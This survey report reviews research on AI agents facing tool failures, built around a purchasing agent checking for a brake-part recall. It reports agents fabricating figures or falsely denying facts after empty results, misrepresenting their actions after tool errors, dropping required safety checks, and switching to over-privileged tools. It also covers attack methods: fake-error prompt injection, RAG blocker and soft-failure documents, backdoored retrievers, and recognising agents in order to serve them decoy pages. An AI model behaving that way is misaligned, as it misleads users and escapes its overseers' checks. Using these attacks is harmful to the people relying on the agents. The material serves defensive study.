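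The team then let the agents work through to a final answer on questions such as how many people work in engineering roles at US companies. Of these 192 complete runs, 94 ended with zero rows. The agent retried with a different value in only 11 of the 94, and none of the 11 recovered a result. Agents looking for information security staff tried "security", "cybersecurity" and "infosec", but the accepted term was "it". One agent dropped the filter, received more than 42 million rows, and then tried "technology".

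In 41% of the zero-row loops, the agent told the user that no such people existed. Some of these answers included a caution, but 28% of the loops ended in an unqualified false denial, such as "There are no people working in engineering roles at US companies." In 12% of the loops, the agent invented a figure, such as five to seven million engineers. The agents made no such denials when the query used an accepted term and returned real rows, so the empty result seems to be the cause.

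Most answers hedged, typically by giving the result as zero and adding that the filter might be wrong or the database incomplete. Li and colleagues object that hedging leaves the problem to a user who knows less than the agent did. That objection is fair when the user only wants a number. In the recall check, a hedge such as "I found no recall, but the search may have missed it" could be useful because it gives the buyer a reason to open the page, unless the agent has already ordered the part.

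Listing every accepted term in the API's schema, the machine-readable description of what it accepts, cut failures on the department field from 88 of 88 attempts to 0 of 89. But only the API's owner can publish that list, and an owner who wants to mislead agents has no reason to. Li and colleagues reached the APIs through Monid, a commercial service with which they disclose an affiliation. They also examined 2,501 public API descriptions unconnected to Monid and found that 40.1% stated at least one constraint in prose that the schema left out.

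### Why a signalled error sometimes fails to produce an honest answer

Sethi and colleagues found no dishonest answers after signalled errors under their deployment prompt, while Kaynar and colleagues found fabrication in 13 to 15% of runs after denied access. The difference is partly due to the tasks. In the lookup test, the model can only report the error or make something up. In the longer tasks, the agent can look for the data elsewhere, and it may pick the wrong file or miscalculate.

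The two studies grade these cases differently. Sethi's grader compared the answer with what the tool had returned, while Kaynar's compared it with the right solution and so counted an honest mistake on an alternative route as fabrication. Honest mistakes are unlikely to account for the whole 13 to 15%, though, because a prompt about honesty more than halved fabrication when access to a file was denied, and such a prompt should do little to fix bad arithmetic.

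The results also depend on which models were tested. In the test that varied only the reply, DeepSeek-V4's rate after an explicit denial was zero and the smaller Llama model's was 33%, so an average over the four agents doesn't describe any one of them. Sethi's rate of zero comes from a single model, a generation newer than either Llama.

OpenAI has run a similar test on its own models, asking them questions that require browsing but giving them a browsing tool that doesn't work. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), o3 answered deceptively 61% of the time and the newer GPT-5 Thinking 11%. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 Thinking on tasks in which it disabled the tools or made them return error codes, and had rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't finish.

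The rate then stayed at about that level. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a test in which every call to the browsing tool returns an error. GPT-5.1 Thinking was deceptive in 9.4% of cases and GPT-5.2 Thinking in 9.1%. OpenAI counts an answer as deceptive if it misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions, a broader definition than Sethi's. Questions about the real world may also lead a model to answer from memory and present the answer as research, which isn't possible with a fictional bank account.

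A clear error message therefore makes an honest report much more likely but doesn't guarantee one. The training results also suggest that tests on older models poorly predict how newer ones handle a visible error.

### Why the same fault can look harmless or dangerous

The studies also report different results for truncated data, but they truncated it in different ways. It was the least harmful silent fault in Sethi's test, with 3.5% dishonest answers, and the most harmful in Kaynar's, with 38.3% fabrication. Sethi's tool cut the reply off before the requested value, so the model could see that the value was missing. Kaynar's tool returned rows that looked complete and that the agent could add up.

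Empty results show a similar gap. After an empty result, 8.1% of answers were dishonest in Sethi's test, but 41% of Li's zero-row loops produced false negatives. An empty reply to a question about a customer's balance is obviously a failure, because every account has a balance, whereas a search for people may well find nobody, which makes zero a valid answer.

In both comparisons, agents went wrong more often when the bad reply could plausibly answer the question. This is a problem for the recall check, because most honest suppliers would return an empty recall list.

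### Newer models and faults that leave no trace

Training a model to handle visible errors does not obviously help it with faults it cannot see. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, asked agents to count the catalogue records that met two or three conditions. In one type of fault, the server ignored a condition and returned a count that was too high, with a normal 200 status code. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, from 2026, reported a wrong count in 59% to 89% of the faulted runs. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate, though it made the fewest mistakes in runs without faults. Seven open-weight models averaged 74.0%.

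These answers can't fairly be called dishonest, because nothing in the server's reply revealed the fault. Finding it took extra queries to check that the number of records that meet a condition and the number that don't add up to the total. If they don't, the server has not answered the question properly. Dip and colleagues had the harness run this check and tested what the agents did with the result.

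Telling the agent that the check had failed was not enough to stop most models from reporting a wrong count. The seven open models still did so in 70.1% of runs. When the prompt also allowed them to answer that the count could not be determined, the figure fell to 18.2%. This matches Sethi's finding that a model needs an acceptable alternative to answering. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the warning alone reduced wrong answers from 89.4% to 11.3%.

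In the most reliable method, the harness withheld any count that failed the check instead of leaving that decision to the model. Only 1.7% of the open models' answers were then wrong. Correct answers also fell, from 16.4% to 2.4% of the faulted runs, and in nearly all the rest the agents said that the count could not be determined. That is acceptable for a safety check before a purchase, because the buyer learns that a person needs to check.

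### From accidental faults to deliberate ones

The faults in these experiments all came from simulated outages and software bugs or from badly documented APIs. The results therefore show a weakness that an attacker could exploit, but not that anyone has exploited it. They also measure only what agents reported in their answers, and a failure can change an agent's later actions in ways that its final report doesn't capture.

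The results give a dishonest supplier more reason to serve a decoy rather than refuse the request. An agent is more likely to answer "no recalls" when it gets an empty recall list with a 200 status than when it gets a 403, and the empty list would look like the result of a badly configured database to anyone who investigated.

Unlike a software bug, a deliberate attacker can also adapt to a defence. Dip and colleagues acknowledge that an API designed with their check in mind could return false counts that add up correctly. A supplier could likewise put enough ordinary text on a decoy page to make it look complete. The measured rates could then be too low for a targeted attack. They could also be too high for an agent that consults a regulator's register as well as the supplier's site, since Sethi's and Dip's agents had no independent source to check.

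Sethi and colleagues suggest turning silent failures into signalled ones before the reply reaches the model. Zhang (2026) proposes the same for web fetchers in *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, which found that 20.9% of pages returned with a 200 status lacked their main content. If a fetcher labelled a blank page or a bot challenge as a failure, the model would be much more likely to report it, but the fetcher would still label a well-made decoy as content.

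## Experiments on how failures change what agents do next

A purchasing agent that cannot open the recall notice can retry the page, try another site or tool, make a new plan that skips the check, or stop and tell the buyer. Companies want agents to recover from failures without help because servers fail often. But recovery also lets an attacker steer an agent without writing any text for it to read. Anyone who can make the right page fail forces the agent to choose again without its best option.

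### Finding another route

*Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents can work around a failure they did not cause. Its benchmark has 830 questions about databases and a library of 4,450 small functions for answering them. The agent had to search the library for suitable functions, and every question had at least two separate solutions. The benchmark could disable the first function the agent chose and return a plain message that the function was unavailable.

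Accuracy fell from 71.4% to 41.1% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and from 60.5% to 38.4% for GPT-4o. Three open-weight models lost between 39% and 45% of their original accuracy. Larger models answered more questions correctly but were no better at withstanding the failures.

The main difficulty was finding a backup. In 53% to 66% of the wrong runs, depending on the model, the right functions never appeared in the agent's search results. When Wang and colleagues gave Qwen 2.5 only the three functions that a question required, disabling one of them reduced its accuracy only slightly. With only useless functions available, Llama 3.3 often stopped early, while Qwen 2.5 usually continued until it ran out of turns.

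These models are all old now, and current ones probably recover better from failures. In the recall check, though, an agent that gives up and tells the buyer so has done its job well enough, while a persistent agent may settle for a worse source than the official notice.

After a tool fails, an agent may switch to a more powerful one than the job needs. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, gave eleven models 544 tasks, each with three narrow tools and three broad ones. A narrow tool might read only the user's calendar, while a broad one could also open email and files. Any of the six could do the job, but the narrow ones returned temporary faults such as connection errors. The researchers counted a violation if the agent used a broad tool before trying every narrow one.

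Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of tasks, and the small Qwen3-8B did it in 64.9%. GPT-5.2 stayed below 10%, but 48 of its 53 violations came after it had already tried a narrow tool. It switched to a broad tool after trying one narrow tool in 13 tasks and after trying two in 35.

Training models to refuse harmful requests slightly reduced violations in one small model and increased them in another. Training aimed at this habit worked better, and lowered Qwen3-8B's violation rate to 27.0%. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) reran the tasks on eight models with each tool's level of access stated in its description. This cut violations by up to 19.3 percentage points, but on most models it mainly delayed the switch to a broader tool until the agent had tried all the narrow ones.

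### Recovery that drops a safety check

Agents can also recover by skipping the step that failed. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Detour Is the Danger*, studied tasks in which that step exists to protect somebody. In one example, an agent has to scan a report for sensitive information, confirm it has permission to share the report, and upload it to an outside service. If the scanner is down, the agent can find another scanner, stop, or upload the report unscanned.

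The attacker in this study can make the protective service fail temporarily, but cannot change the user's request, the tools or the written procedures. Ma and colleagues suggest that an attacker might do this by controlling another program that shares the scanner's usage quota. Using up the quota would block the scans while the upload service keeps working.

The researchers built twelve task templates, covering file changes, uploads and database queries, and tested seven models on them in 756 runs. A third of the runs had no injected faults, a third had random faults, and a third had faults aimed at the protective service. The researchers checked what had happened to the files, uploads and queries instead of relying on the agents' reports.

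| Condition | Runs that ended normally | Protection missing for any reason | Protection lost after a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| No faults | 251 | 33.5% | – |
| Random faults | 247 | 37.2% | 9 runs (3.6%) |
| Targeted faults | 249 | 49.4% | 41 runs (16.5%) |

*Runs in which the agent carried out a sensitive operation without the required protection.*

The agents skipped required protections in a third of runs even without faults, so faults explain only part of the problem. They do seem to explain the increase. With targeted faults, the overall rate was 15.9 points higher than with none, close to the 16.5% of runs in which the team saw an agent drop a protection after a fault. Random faults often missed the run's protective step altogether, so the gap between 41 for targeted faults and 9 for random ones does not show that a targeted fault is more than four times as dangerous once it hits that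 step.

The models responded differently to the faults. Targeted faults raised Qwen Plus's rate of missing protection by 58.3 percentage points. GPT-4.1 mini never dropped a protection after a fault, but only because it seldom used one. It worked unprotected from the start in 25 of its 36 targeted runs. DeepSeek Flash kept the protection in all 36 of its targeted runs. Most of the seven models date from 2024 or 2025, so the average is weak evidence about the newest ones.

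The agent still completed the task in 39 of the 50 runs that lost protection after a fault. In the upload example, the report arrives at the right address and the user gets a confirmation. Scanned and unscanned reports look the same on arrival, so neither the user nor a test that checks only for delivery would notice the missing scan. It would be noticed only if the report contained something private and somebody later found it.

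Labelling a failure clearly makes an agent more likely to report it honestly, as the lookup experiments showed, but it did little to stop agents from dropping the protection. In a second study of 1,296 runs with four models, the failed service gave its status in one of three ways. Agents dropped the protection in 43 of 143 runs when the service reported a failure, 44 of 143 when it reported that the check was incomplete, and 48 of 142 when it gave the status as unknown.

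In 68 runs, the agent went ahead even after a verification tool returned a genuine negative result, showing that the check had not succeeded. DeepSeek V4 Pro dropped the protection more often when the service could fail repeatedly, from 7 of 36 runs when it failed once to 16 when it could fail twice and 20 when it could fail three times. Qwen Plus, which already dropped the protection in about a third of runs with a single failure, showed no such trend.

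### Tying the requirement to the effect

A written procedure makes the scan one step in a plan, so the agent can drop the scan when it replaces the plan. Ma and colleagues built a system, ARGUS, that attaches the requirement to the upload itself. However often the agent changes its plan, it cannot upload without a valid scan.

ARGUS has three parts. The first keeps the operator's list of conditions that must be met before each sensitive operation. It also records the evidence for each condition and ties it to a particular object. A scan counts as evidence only if it succeeds, and only for the exact file contents and destination it covered, so editing the file invalidates the scan.

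The second part tests a proposed recovery plan on copies of the files. If a task requires a backup before an edit, the agent may use any copying tool, but a plan that edits the file first fails because the original contents are gone. The third part checks the conditions again just before the real operation, in case something has changed since the test. This check applies to direct tool calls as well as approved plans, so the agent can't avoid it by switching tools.

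The team compared three set-ups in 864 further runs. Agents lost a protection in 97 of 288 scheduled runs without enforcement and in none of the 576 with it. The enforcement gate is meant to block every unprotected upload, so the zero shows only that the gate worked on these tasks.

Task completion is a more informative result. All enforced runs blocked the unsafe operation, and half also gave the agent guidance on which conditions were missing and how to meet them. When the protective service failed, GPT-4o mini completed 9 of 35 tasks with blocking alone and 21 of 33 with guidance. DeepSeek Flash went from 28 of 36 to 35 of 35. Guidance helped Qwen Plus less, and DeepSeek V4 Pro hardly needed it.

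The gate protects only the operations that pass through it, and only if somebody writes its conditions correctly. For the brake part, a company could similarly make its ordering system refuse any order without a completed recall check. If the supplier's site then returned a 403, the sale would not go through. To guard against a decoy as well, the rule would have to require an independent source such as the regulator's register.

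### Error messages that carry instructions

In Ma's experiments, the attacker supplies only the failure, and the agent makes the bad decision itself. Other researchers have tested planted instructions disguised as error messages.

In *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten models connected to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such connections. In the false-error attack, a malicious tool returns an invented error that requires the agent to do something harmful, such as shutting down a program on the user's computer, before it can get the result it requested. In another attack, a malicious tool returns a message that it has been replaced and directs the agent to a second malicious tool, which requests information it does not need. This attack succeeds if the agent provides that information.

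| Model | False error with an instruction | False notice of a replacement tool |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.31% | 75.00% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 17.05% | 43.75% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.02% | 23.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.02% | 42.50% |
| Qwen3 30B | 25.86% | 8.75% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27.21% | 70.00% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.92% | 93.75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65.90% | 87.50% |
| Qwen3 8B | 66.55% | 16.25% |
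| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 85.25% | 76.25% |
| Average | 39.21% | 53.75% |

*Attack success rates in MCP Security Bench.*

Zhang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are generally easier to attack because they are better at using tools and following instructions, but GPT-5's result on false errors doesn't fit that pattern. Disguising an attack as an error message also doesn't seem especially effective. The average success rate was somewhat higher, at 45.69%, when the tool's reply was made to look like a message from the user.

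*Risky-Bench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models as assistants for food delivery, local services and travel booking. In one case, the agent tried to place a dinner order and the ordering tool returned a fake error message that the account was frozen and could be unlocked only by making a tiny payment on an unrelated order. The agent paid, then falsely assured the user that the unrelated order was a "special system-generated verification order".

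The study reports a combined success rate for fake errors and attacks that add an instruction to an otherwise valid result. In the delivery tasks, these attacks succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 in 44% of cases, Gemini 3 Flash in 56%, GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2 in 72%, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen Plus in 88%, and Doubao-Seed-1.8 in every case. Hostile text in shop listings succeeded in only 4% to 16% of cases. Zheng and colleagues infer that agents trust a tool's reply more than a listing's content, though the requested actions also differed between the two kinds of attack.

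A reminder of the safety rules in the agent's standing instructions lowered the average attack success rate for tool replies from about 74% to 45%. Letting a model reason before acting usually made these attacks more successful, apparently because the model used its reasoning to justify complying.

These rates are higher than the 16.5% in Ma's targeted runs, but the tasks and definitions of success differ too much to compare them directly. The attacks also need different defences. Filtering out planted instructions, or training a model to ignore them, would not help against a plain failure, because the agent could still skip the scan in response.

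### Whether a blocked page sends agents to a substitute

An attacker might combine a plain fetch failure with a page of its own. The supplier could block the recall notice and run a separate parts-information site that lists no recall for the brake part, without needing to put instructions to the agent on either page. An agent that looked elsewhere after the failure might find that site, believe it and place the order.

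No published experiment appears to have led an agent to an attacker's substitute by blocking an official web page. The false replacement notice in MCP Security Bench comes fairly close. GPT-5 almost never obeyed a false error message, but it accepted the substitute tool and gave it the information in 75% of cases. However, the attacker named the substitute, so the agent did not have to find it. In *Mind the Web* (2025), researchers diverted an agent from one website to another, but they used planted instructions.

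Malla and Siby (2026), in *From Monoliths to Swarms*, designed a test with more of the necessary parts. An agent tries to buy a product from a simulated shop, but the checkout always returns an error. The agent searches a forum, where an attacker has posted a false fix that requires uploading the user's login data to the attacker's site. However, the user had already told the agent to look online for fixes and apply them. The forum post is also a set of instructions, and the error represents an ordinary fault that the attacker did not cause.

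To test the recall case, researchers would need a closed copy of a small part of the web, so that nobody else could read the false pages. It would contain the official notice, the attacker's substitute and an honest alternative, such as the regulator's register, that a good agent could use instead of the substitute. The products should be fictional, so that the model can't answer from memory, and the user's request shouldn't specify what to do if a page fails.

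The substitute should contain a false fact but no instructions, because with instructions the experiment would mostly measure prompt injection. Researchers would compare how often agents rely on the substitute when the official page works and when it fails, with the same search results in both cases. The difference is the effect of blocking the page. A third set of runs, with the official page blocked and no substitute available, would show how many agents order the part because they skip the check.

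The experiment should also vary the type of failure, because a 403, a 404, a timeout and a blank page may lead to different choices. It should vary the substitute's position in the search results too, since an agent may open only the first few. For each run, the researchers would record which pages the agent opened, which one it relied on, whether it mentioned the failure and whether it placed the order.

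The experiment would not have to be very large. Suppose 10% of runs rely on the substitute when the official page works and 20% do when it fails. About 200 independent runs in each condition would give an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. The runs would have to cover many products and questions, because 200 repetitions of one task would show only how agents handle that task.

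The result is hard to predict from existing work. The older agents in *Hell or High Water* often failed to find any alternative, and in those cases they would have reached neither a substitute nor the regulator's register. A more persistent agent is more likely to reach both, and its answer then depends on which one it believes.

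## Experiments on hiding evidence from search and retrieval

If an attacker keeps a recall notice out of an agent's search results, the agent sees no failed fetch that it could report. Researchers have studied this kind of suppression mainly in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems, because they control the document collection and can ask the same question with and without the attack.

### Five places on a list

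Many RAG systems use an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The system scores each document by its similarity to the question and passes the k highest-scoring documents (often k = 5) to the language model.

Suppose the lift company keeps its suppliers' documents in such a system, and the buyer asks whether the brake part is under recall. An attacker then adds its own page. The scores below are invented.

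| Document | Similarity to the question | Place before | Place after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's product page | 0.88 | 1 | 1 |
| Attacker's guide to brake safety | 0.86 | – | 2 |
| Fitting instructions | 0.85 | 2 | 3 |
| Maintenance schedule | 0.83 | 3 | 4 |
| Customer questions | 0.82 | 4 | 5 |
| Recall notice | 0.80 | 5 | 6 |

The recall notice is still in the collection, but the attacker's guide has pushed it down to sixth place, and the model reads only the top five documents. This works even if everything in the guide is true. If the model read six documents, the notice would be included again, but only until the attacker added a second page and pushed it down to seventh.

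An attacker can also leave the notice in the top five and add a document that stops the model from using it. Reading more documents then helps much less, because the model already has the notice.

### Blocker documents

Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024), in *Machine Against the RAG*, showed that adding a single document can make a system decline to answer a question it had previously answered. They call this a blocker document and suggest that a business owner might use one to keep bad reviews out of an AI-written summary. They assume the attacker can add and edit one document, can query the system without limit, and knows the exact wording of the question to block. The attacker cannot change other documents or see the system's internals.

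A blocker begins with its target question, so it scores highly for similarity. The system retrieved more than 97% of the blockers for their target questions and none for other questions. The rest of the document stops the model from answering. In the main version of the attack, this part is a 50-token string with no readable instruction. A program changes the string a little at a time, queries the system after each change, and keeps the version whose reply comes closest to a chosen refusal, such as "I don't know".

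The team tested six small open-weight models on 100 questions from each of two collections, one of Wikipedia articles and one of web pages. They counted only the questions the system answered without a blocker. The attack stopped between 28% and 73% of those answers, depending on the model, the collection, the embedding model and the type of refusal.

A blocker takes up one of the five places for retrieved documents, so the system might have failed because it lost a useful document. To check, Shafran and colleagues removed the blocker and gave the models only the remaining four documents. The smaller Llama 2 model then lost 10% of its answers, Mistral lost 5% and the smaller Vicuna model lost none, so the blocker's text caused most of the failures.

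The system's standing instructions probably helped the attack by making the model more likely to refuse. They told it to use only the retrieved documents and to reply "I don't know" if those were insufficient.

Blockers made for the small models stopped only 0% to 13% of answers from larger ones such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The team also made blockers directly for three larger models, using ten questions for each. These blockers stopped three answers from GPT-4o mini, one from GPT-4o and three from Gemini 1.5 Flash. This is too little data to show whether larger models are safer.

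The optimised blockers are also easy to detect, because they look like gibberish. Their perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model, averaged 291, compared with 16 for ordinary documents. Rewording the user's question cut the attack's success rate to between 2% and 16%.

### Answers that stay fluent but lose their use

Later work removed some of these weaknesses. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that causes a "soft failure", a fluent, on-topic reply that commits to nothing. In the recall check, the agent might write that several sources discuss the part's safety but disagree about which production years are affected, and that the buyer should consult the manufacturer.

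The attack again adds one document that starts with the question, but a language model writes the rest in normal prose. The text gives the answering model a reason to hedge, such as an invented conflict between sources or a claim that the records are incomplete. Another model scores each reply for usefulness from 1 to 5, and the program keeps revising the text until the score is close to 3. Scores below 2 count as refusals and scores from 2 to 3.5 as soft failures.

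The researchers sampled 100 questions from each of three collections and dropped those that the system couldn't answer well without the attack. The main tests used two Llama 2 models and Mistral. In these tests, 80% to 98% of the replies became soft failures, and at most 15% became refusals.

Zhang and colleagues enlarged the retrieval window to separate the two ways of hiding evidence. The system read five documents without the attack and six with it, so the attacker's document could not push out any of the original five, and the loss had to come from the added text. The researchers call this context contamination, as opposed to information starvation, which results when a document goes missing. Their figures therefore measure only contamination. In an ordinary system that always reads five documents, an attacker would benefit from both.

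Defences that worked against the gibberish blockers did little here. On the Wikipedia questions, a perplexity filter was barely better than chance at picking out the attacker's documents. Rewording the questions reduced soft failures only from 97% to 91%. Having the model read ten documents didn't help either, although it had cut the success rate of the gibberish blockers from 66% to 51% on one model and from 39% to 26% on another.

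The documents also transferred better to other models. Those written for the smaller Llama 2 model caused soft failures in 67% of replies from GPT-4.1 mini, 71% from Gemini 2.5 Flash and 47% from Claude 3.5 Haiku. All three are small, inexpensive models from 2024 or 2025, so the results don't show how the strongest current models would respond.

GPT-4.1 mini graded the replies both while the program was improving the documents and in the final test, which could make the attack look more successful than it was. But when the team compared four different graders on one collection, the share of replies graded as soft failures ranged only from 81% to 91%.

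The category is also broad. One reply counted as a success even though it still named the right place, Bass Lake, among several invented alternatives. A reader would see the right answer but have less confidence in it.

A supplier trying to sell recalled parts would gain little from a soft failure, because a buyer who reads that sources disagree about a recall has good reason to check. The attack better suits someone who wants a question to go unanswered, such as a person whose criminal record appears in news articles.

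### Tampering with the retriever

Blockers and soft-failure documents both require the attacker to get a document into the collection. Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Backdoor in the Loop*, studied an attacker who instead tampers with the retriever, the model that ranks the documents. Good retrievers are expensive to train, so many developers download one from a public repository. An attacker could publish a retriever that ranks documents normally unless a question contains a certain trigger, in which case it ranks irrelevant ones higher.

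These tests target a search agent built on a small Qwen model. The agent searches Wikipedia, reads three passages, and decides whether to search again or answer. After the first search, it writes its own queries, which the attacker can't control. But the system attaches the user's original question to every query, so a trigger in the question is included in every search. A system that sent only the agent's new query might lose the trigger after the first round.

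The team tested two retrievers on 1,000 questions from each of two collections. They scored answers with F1, here the word overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one. Without the trigger, the tampered retrievers scored within two points of the originals, so an ordinary quality test would not have exposed them. With the trigger, the score fell by 19 to 31 points, in one case from 54.0 to 25.6.

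The trigger can be a common word that users type anyway. On 90 unaltered questions that contained such a word, the score was 14 to 35 points lower than with the original retriever.

The attack also changes the agent's later searches, because the agent writes each query after reading the last results. Xu and colleagues counted the searches but didn't analyse the wording of the queries. One version of the attack favours passages that tend to make an agent keep searching. At its strongest setting, searches were 78% to 88% longer and took 80% to 126% more time, and the answers were 24 to 29 points worse. The extra searching didn't make up for the missing evidence, because each new search went through the same retriever.

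Another version promoted a single article about Pavia Cathedral to first place in more than 99% of searches. When asked about the helicopter that carries the US president, the agent answered "Leonardo da Vinci", a name that appears in the article.

Retraining the tampered retriever on clean data for up to 30 passes did not remove the problem, and the triggered score stayed at least 23 points below the normal one. But the attacker first has to persuade a developer to install the retriever, which a supplier that controls only its own website cannot do. The lift company would be exposed if it had built its document search on a free model from an untrustworthy source.

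### Whether the attack text reaches the model

Many studies of attacks on RAG systems skip the search and place the hostile document directly in front of the model. In *Can It Reach the Generator?*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how much this inflates the results, using seven published attacks that alter a product's description so that a shopping assistant will recommend it. These attacks promote products rather than suppress evidence, but they have to pass through the same search.

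In the test system, a retriever selected ten products, Qwen3-8B reranked them, and the same model then read the top five and recommended three. The researchers attacked products originally ranked tenth. They then rebuilt the search index, because changing a description can also change whether the retriever finds the product.

The retriever failed to return about a fifth of the altered products when the attack started from tenth place, and about an eighth when it started from sixth. Averaged over all seven attacks, about 23% of the altered products were recommended, compared with 30% when the test skipped retrieval.

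| Type of attack | Passed the retriever | Recommended, retrieval skipped | Recommended, full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed text telling the model to ignore its task | 59% | 44% | 15% |
| Text refined by a language model (three attacks) | 92% | 54% | 47% |
| Strings optimised using the model's internals (three attacks) | 75% | 2% | 1% |

*Averages over two retrievers, for products originally ranked tenth.*

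The fixed text lost the most because it diluted the product description and made it less similar to the user's query. One of the attacks refined by a language model did slightly better in the full system, with 54% against 50%, because its text repeated the user's query several times and the retriever ranked it higher. The optimised strings barely worked under either condition, so their failure can't be attributed to retrieval.

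The blocker studies already used a real retriever, so subtracting another fifth from their success rates would be wrong. Their documents were nearly always retrieved because they opened with the user's exact question, which an attacker often can't predict. When Zhang and colleagues removed the question from their documents in one test, the share that reached the top five fell from 99% to 71%. Soft failures fell less, from 81% to 74%, perhaps because the system was reading six documents. Neither blocker study used a reranker, which sometimes helped the attacker in the shopping test.

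Promoting one result can also suppress another. In the shopping test, the attack that repeated the query got its product into the top five in 63% to 73% of cases, displacing another product each time. Yin and colleagues did not measure what users lost. If the missing item were a recall notice instead of a rival product, the displacement would matter more than the promotion. A commercial web search engine might respond differently from these systems, since it can also use signals such as a site's reputation.

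### A search tool that can report a miss

A typical retriever returns its five best matches even when none of them contains the answer, so a failed search looks the same as a successful one. In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) tested what agents do when the tool reports that it found no answer.

They used an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages and 557 questions, of which 257 were real search queries and 300 required facts from more than one article. They ran each question once with the full index and once with the evidence deleted. To delete the evidence, they removed every passage of the articles that held the answer, and any other passage containing the answer's wording, so that a correct answer could come only from the model's memory.

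With the evidence gone, the ordinary tool returned five irrelevant passages. Many agents answered anyway, and 65% of the wrong answers contained a phrase copied from one of those passages.

The team then replaced the passages with one of five messages:

- a bare code meaning that there was no result
- an empty list
- an explanation that the search had found nothing reliable and that the index might not contain the information
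- the same explanation, with advice to try another query or answer "unknown"
- a warning of low confidence, followed by the usual five passages

For three of the seven agents, the explanation raised abstention on these questions from 24.4% to 83.7% on average and cut wrong answers from 64.5% to 10.5%. Abstention was about 79% with either the bare code or the empty list, and 92.5% with the added advice. The warning raised it only to 29.2%, apparently because the agents still had passages to answer from.

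| Agent | Usual five passages | Explanation | Explanation with advice | Usual passages, with a rule in the system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14% | 94% | 97% | 19% |
| Qwen3-32B | 31% | 100% | 100% | 42% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 57% | 81% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2% | 3% | 5% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1% | 4% | 6% | 21% |
| Search-R1 | 0% | 1% | 5% | – |

*Abstention when the evidence was missing, averaged over the two sets of questions. The rule told the agent to answer "unknown" unless the search results supported an answer.*

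The average of 83.7% hides a weak result. On the real search queries, the explanation raised Haiku's abstention only from 16% to 34%.

Search-R1, a small model trained to search, almost never abstained. Its training had rewarded exact correct answers but not "unknown". In 72% of its wrong answers after a reported miss, its reasoning included a finding that the search had not returned. The seventh agent, the older Claude Sonnet 4.6, also changed little on the real search queries, from 5% to 7%.

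These results assume a tool that always detects missing evidence, which was possible only because the researchers had deleted the evidence themselves. A real search tool would have to estimate whether evidence is missing, and the realistic detectors they tried did much worse. With Qwen3-8B, a detector based on search scores flagged a miss in only 16% to 37% of the unanswerable questions, and abstention rose to about 26%. A language model that judged the passages caught 61% to 71%, but it also rejected results for roughly a third of the questions that the index could answer, and an agent that follows the tool loses a good answer each time.

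Such detectors would probably do even worse against an attacker, because they look for passages that match the question poorly. A blocker, or a page written to displace the recall notice, matches the question very well.

Each question also had an answer, so an agent that found nothing could tell that something was missing. In the recall check, by contrast, an empty result is believable, as in the earlier experiments on commercial APIs. Stating explicitly that the index may be incomplete should make a false "no recall" less likely.

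### Why a stronger model may be harder to stop

Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 mostly answered from memory. After the explained message, they were right without any supporting passage in 39% of the runs and wrong in about 43%. Nearly all the other runs ended with no answer. The scoring was strict about wording, so the true share of wrong answers is probably somewhat lower.

A model that has learned more has more knowledge to use when a search fails. The message indicates only that the index lacks the information, so a model that remembers the answer to a question about Wikipedia can reasonably give it. The basic instructions also allowed this, since they called for "unknown" only if the agent could not answer. A system prompt rule requiring evidence from the search affected these two models more than any tool message did, but even with it they abstained in only 17% of runs. They evidently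 had trouble telling remembered answers from guesses.

Size alone doesn't explain the difference, and training seems to matter at least as much as knowledge. Qwen3-32B obeyed the message slightly more often than the smaller Qwen3-8B, while Search-R1, also a small model, ignored it completely. Opus 5.5, the more accurate of the two newer Claude models, was about as hard to stop as Sonnet 5.5.

Ignoring the message can also protect the user. Qwen3-32B abstained in nearly every run when the tool reported a miss, so an attacker who could forge that report could stop it from answering almost any question. Opus 5.5 would often give the right answer anyway if the fact was well known and had not changed since its training.

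A model's memory can't supply private facts, such as the lift company's own service records, because they were not in its training data. Memory can also mislead the buyer about recent facts. If the supplier issued the recall last week, a model trained months ago may still say the part is safe. Chandradevan and colleagues did not test private or outdated facts, and acknowledge that agents may behave differently with them. A safety notice is valuable mainly because it is new, so the model's memory is unlikely to contain one that an attacker hides.

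## Demonstrations of pages that recognise an agent and serve it a different version

Burying the recall notice in search results does not stop an agent that already has its address from requesting the page. A supplier who wants to sell the part by deceiving agents, while still showing buyers the true notice, must first recognise which requests come from agents.

### How a site tells an agent from a person

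The easiest way to recognise an agent is by its User-Agent header. The big AI companies' fetchers usually identify themselves there by name, so a server can detect them with a single rule. That rule misses agents that work through an ordinary browser. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*, point out that many of these send the same generic User-Agent as a person's browser. If the agent runs on the user's own computer, its requests also come from a home or office IP address.

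A script in the page can collect further clues, such as the screen size, fonts and time zone, which together form a browser fingerprint. Agents that run in a data centre tend to share a few unusual fingerprints, but an agent that runs on a laptop mostly has that laptop's fingerprint.

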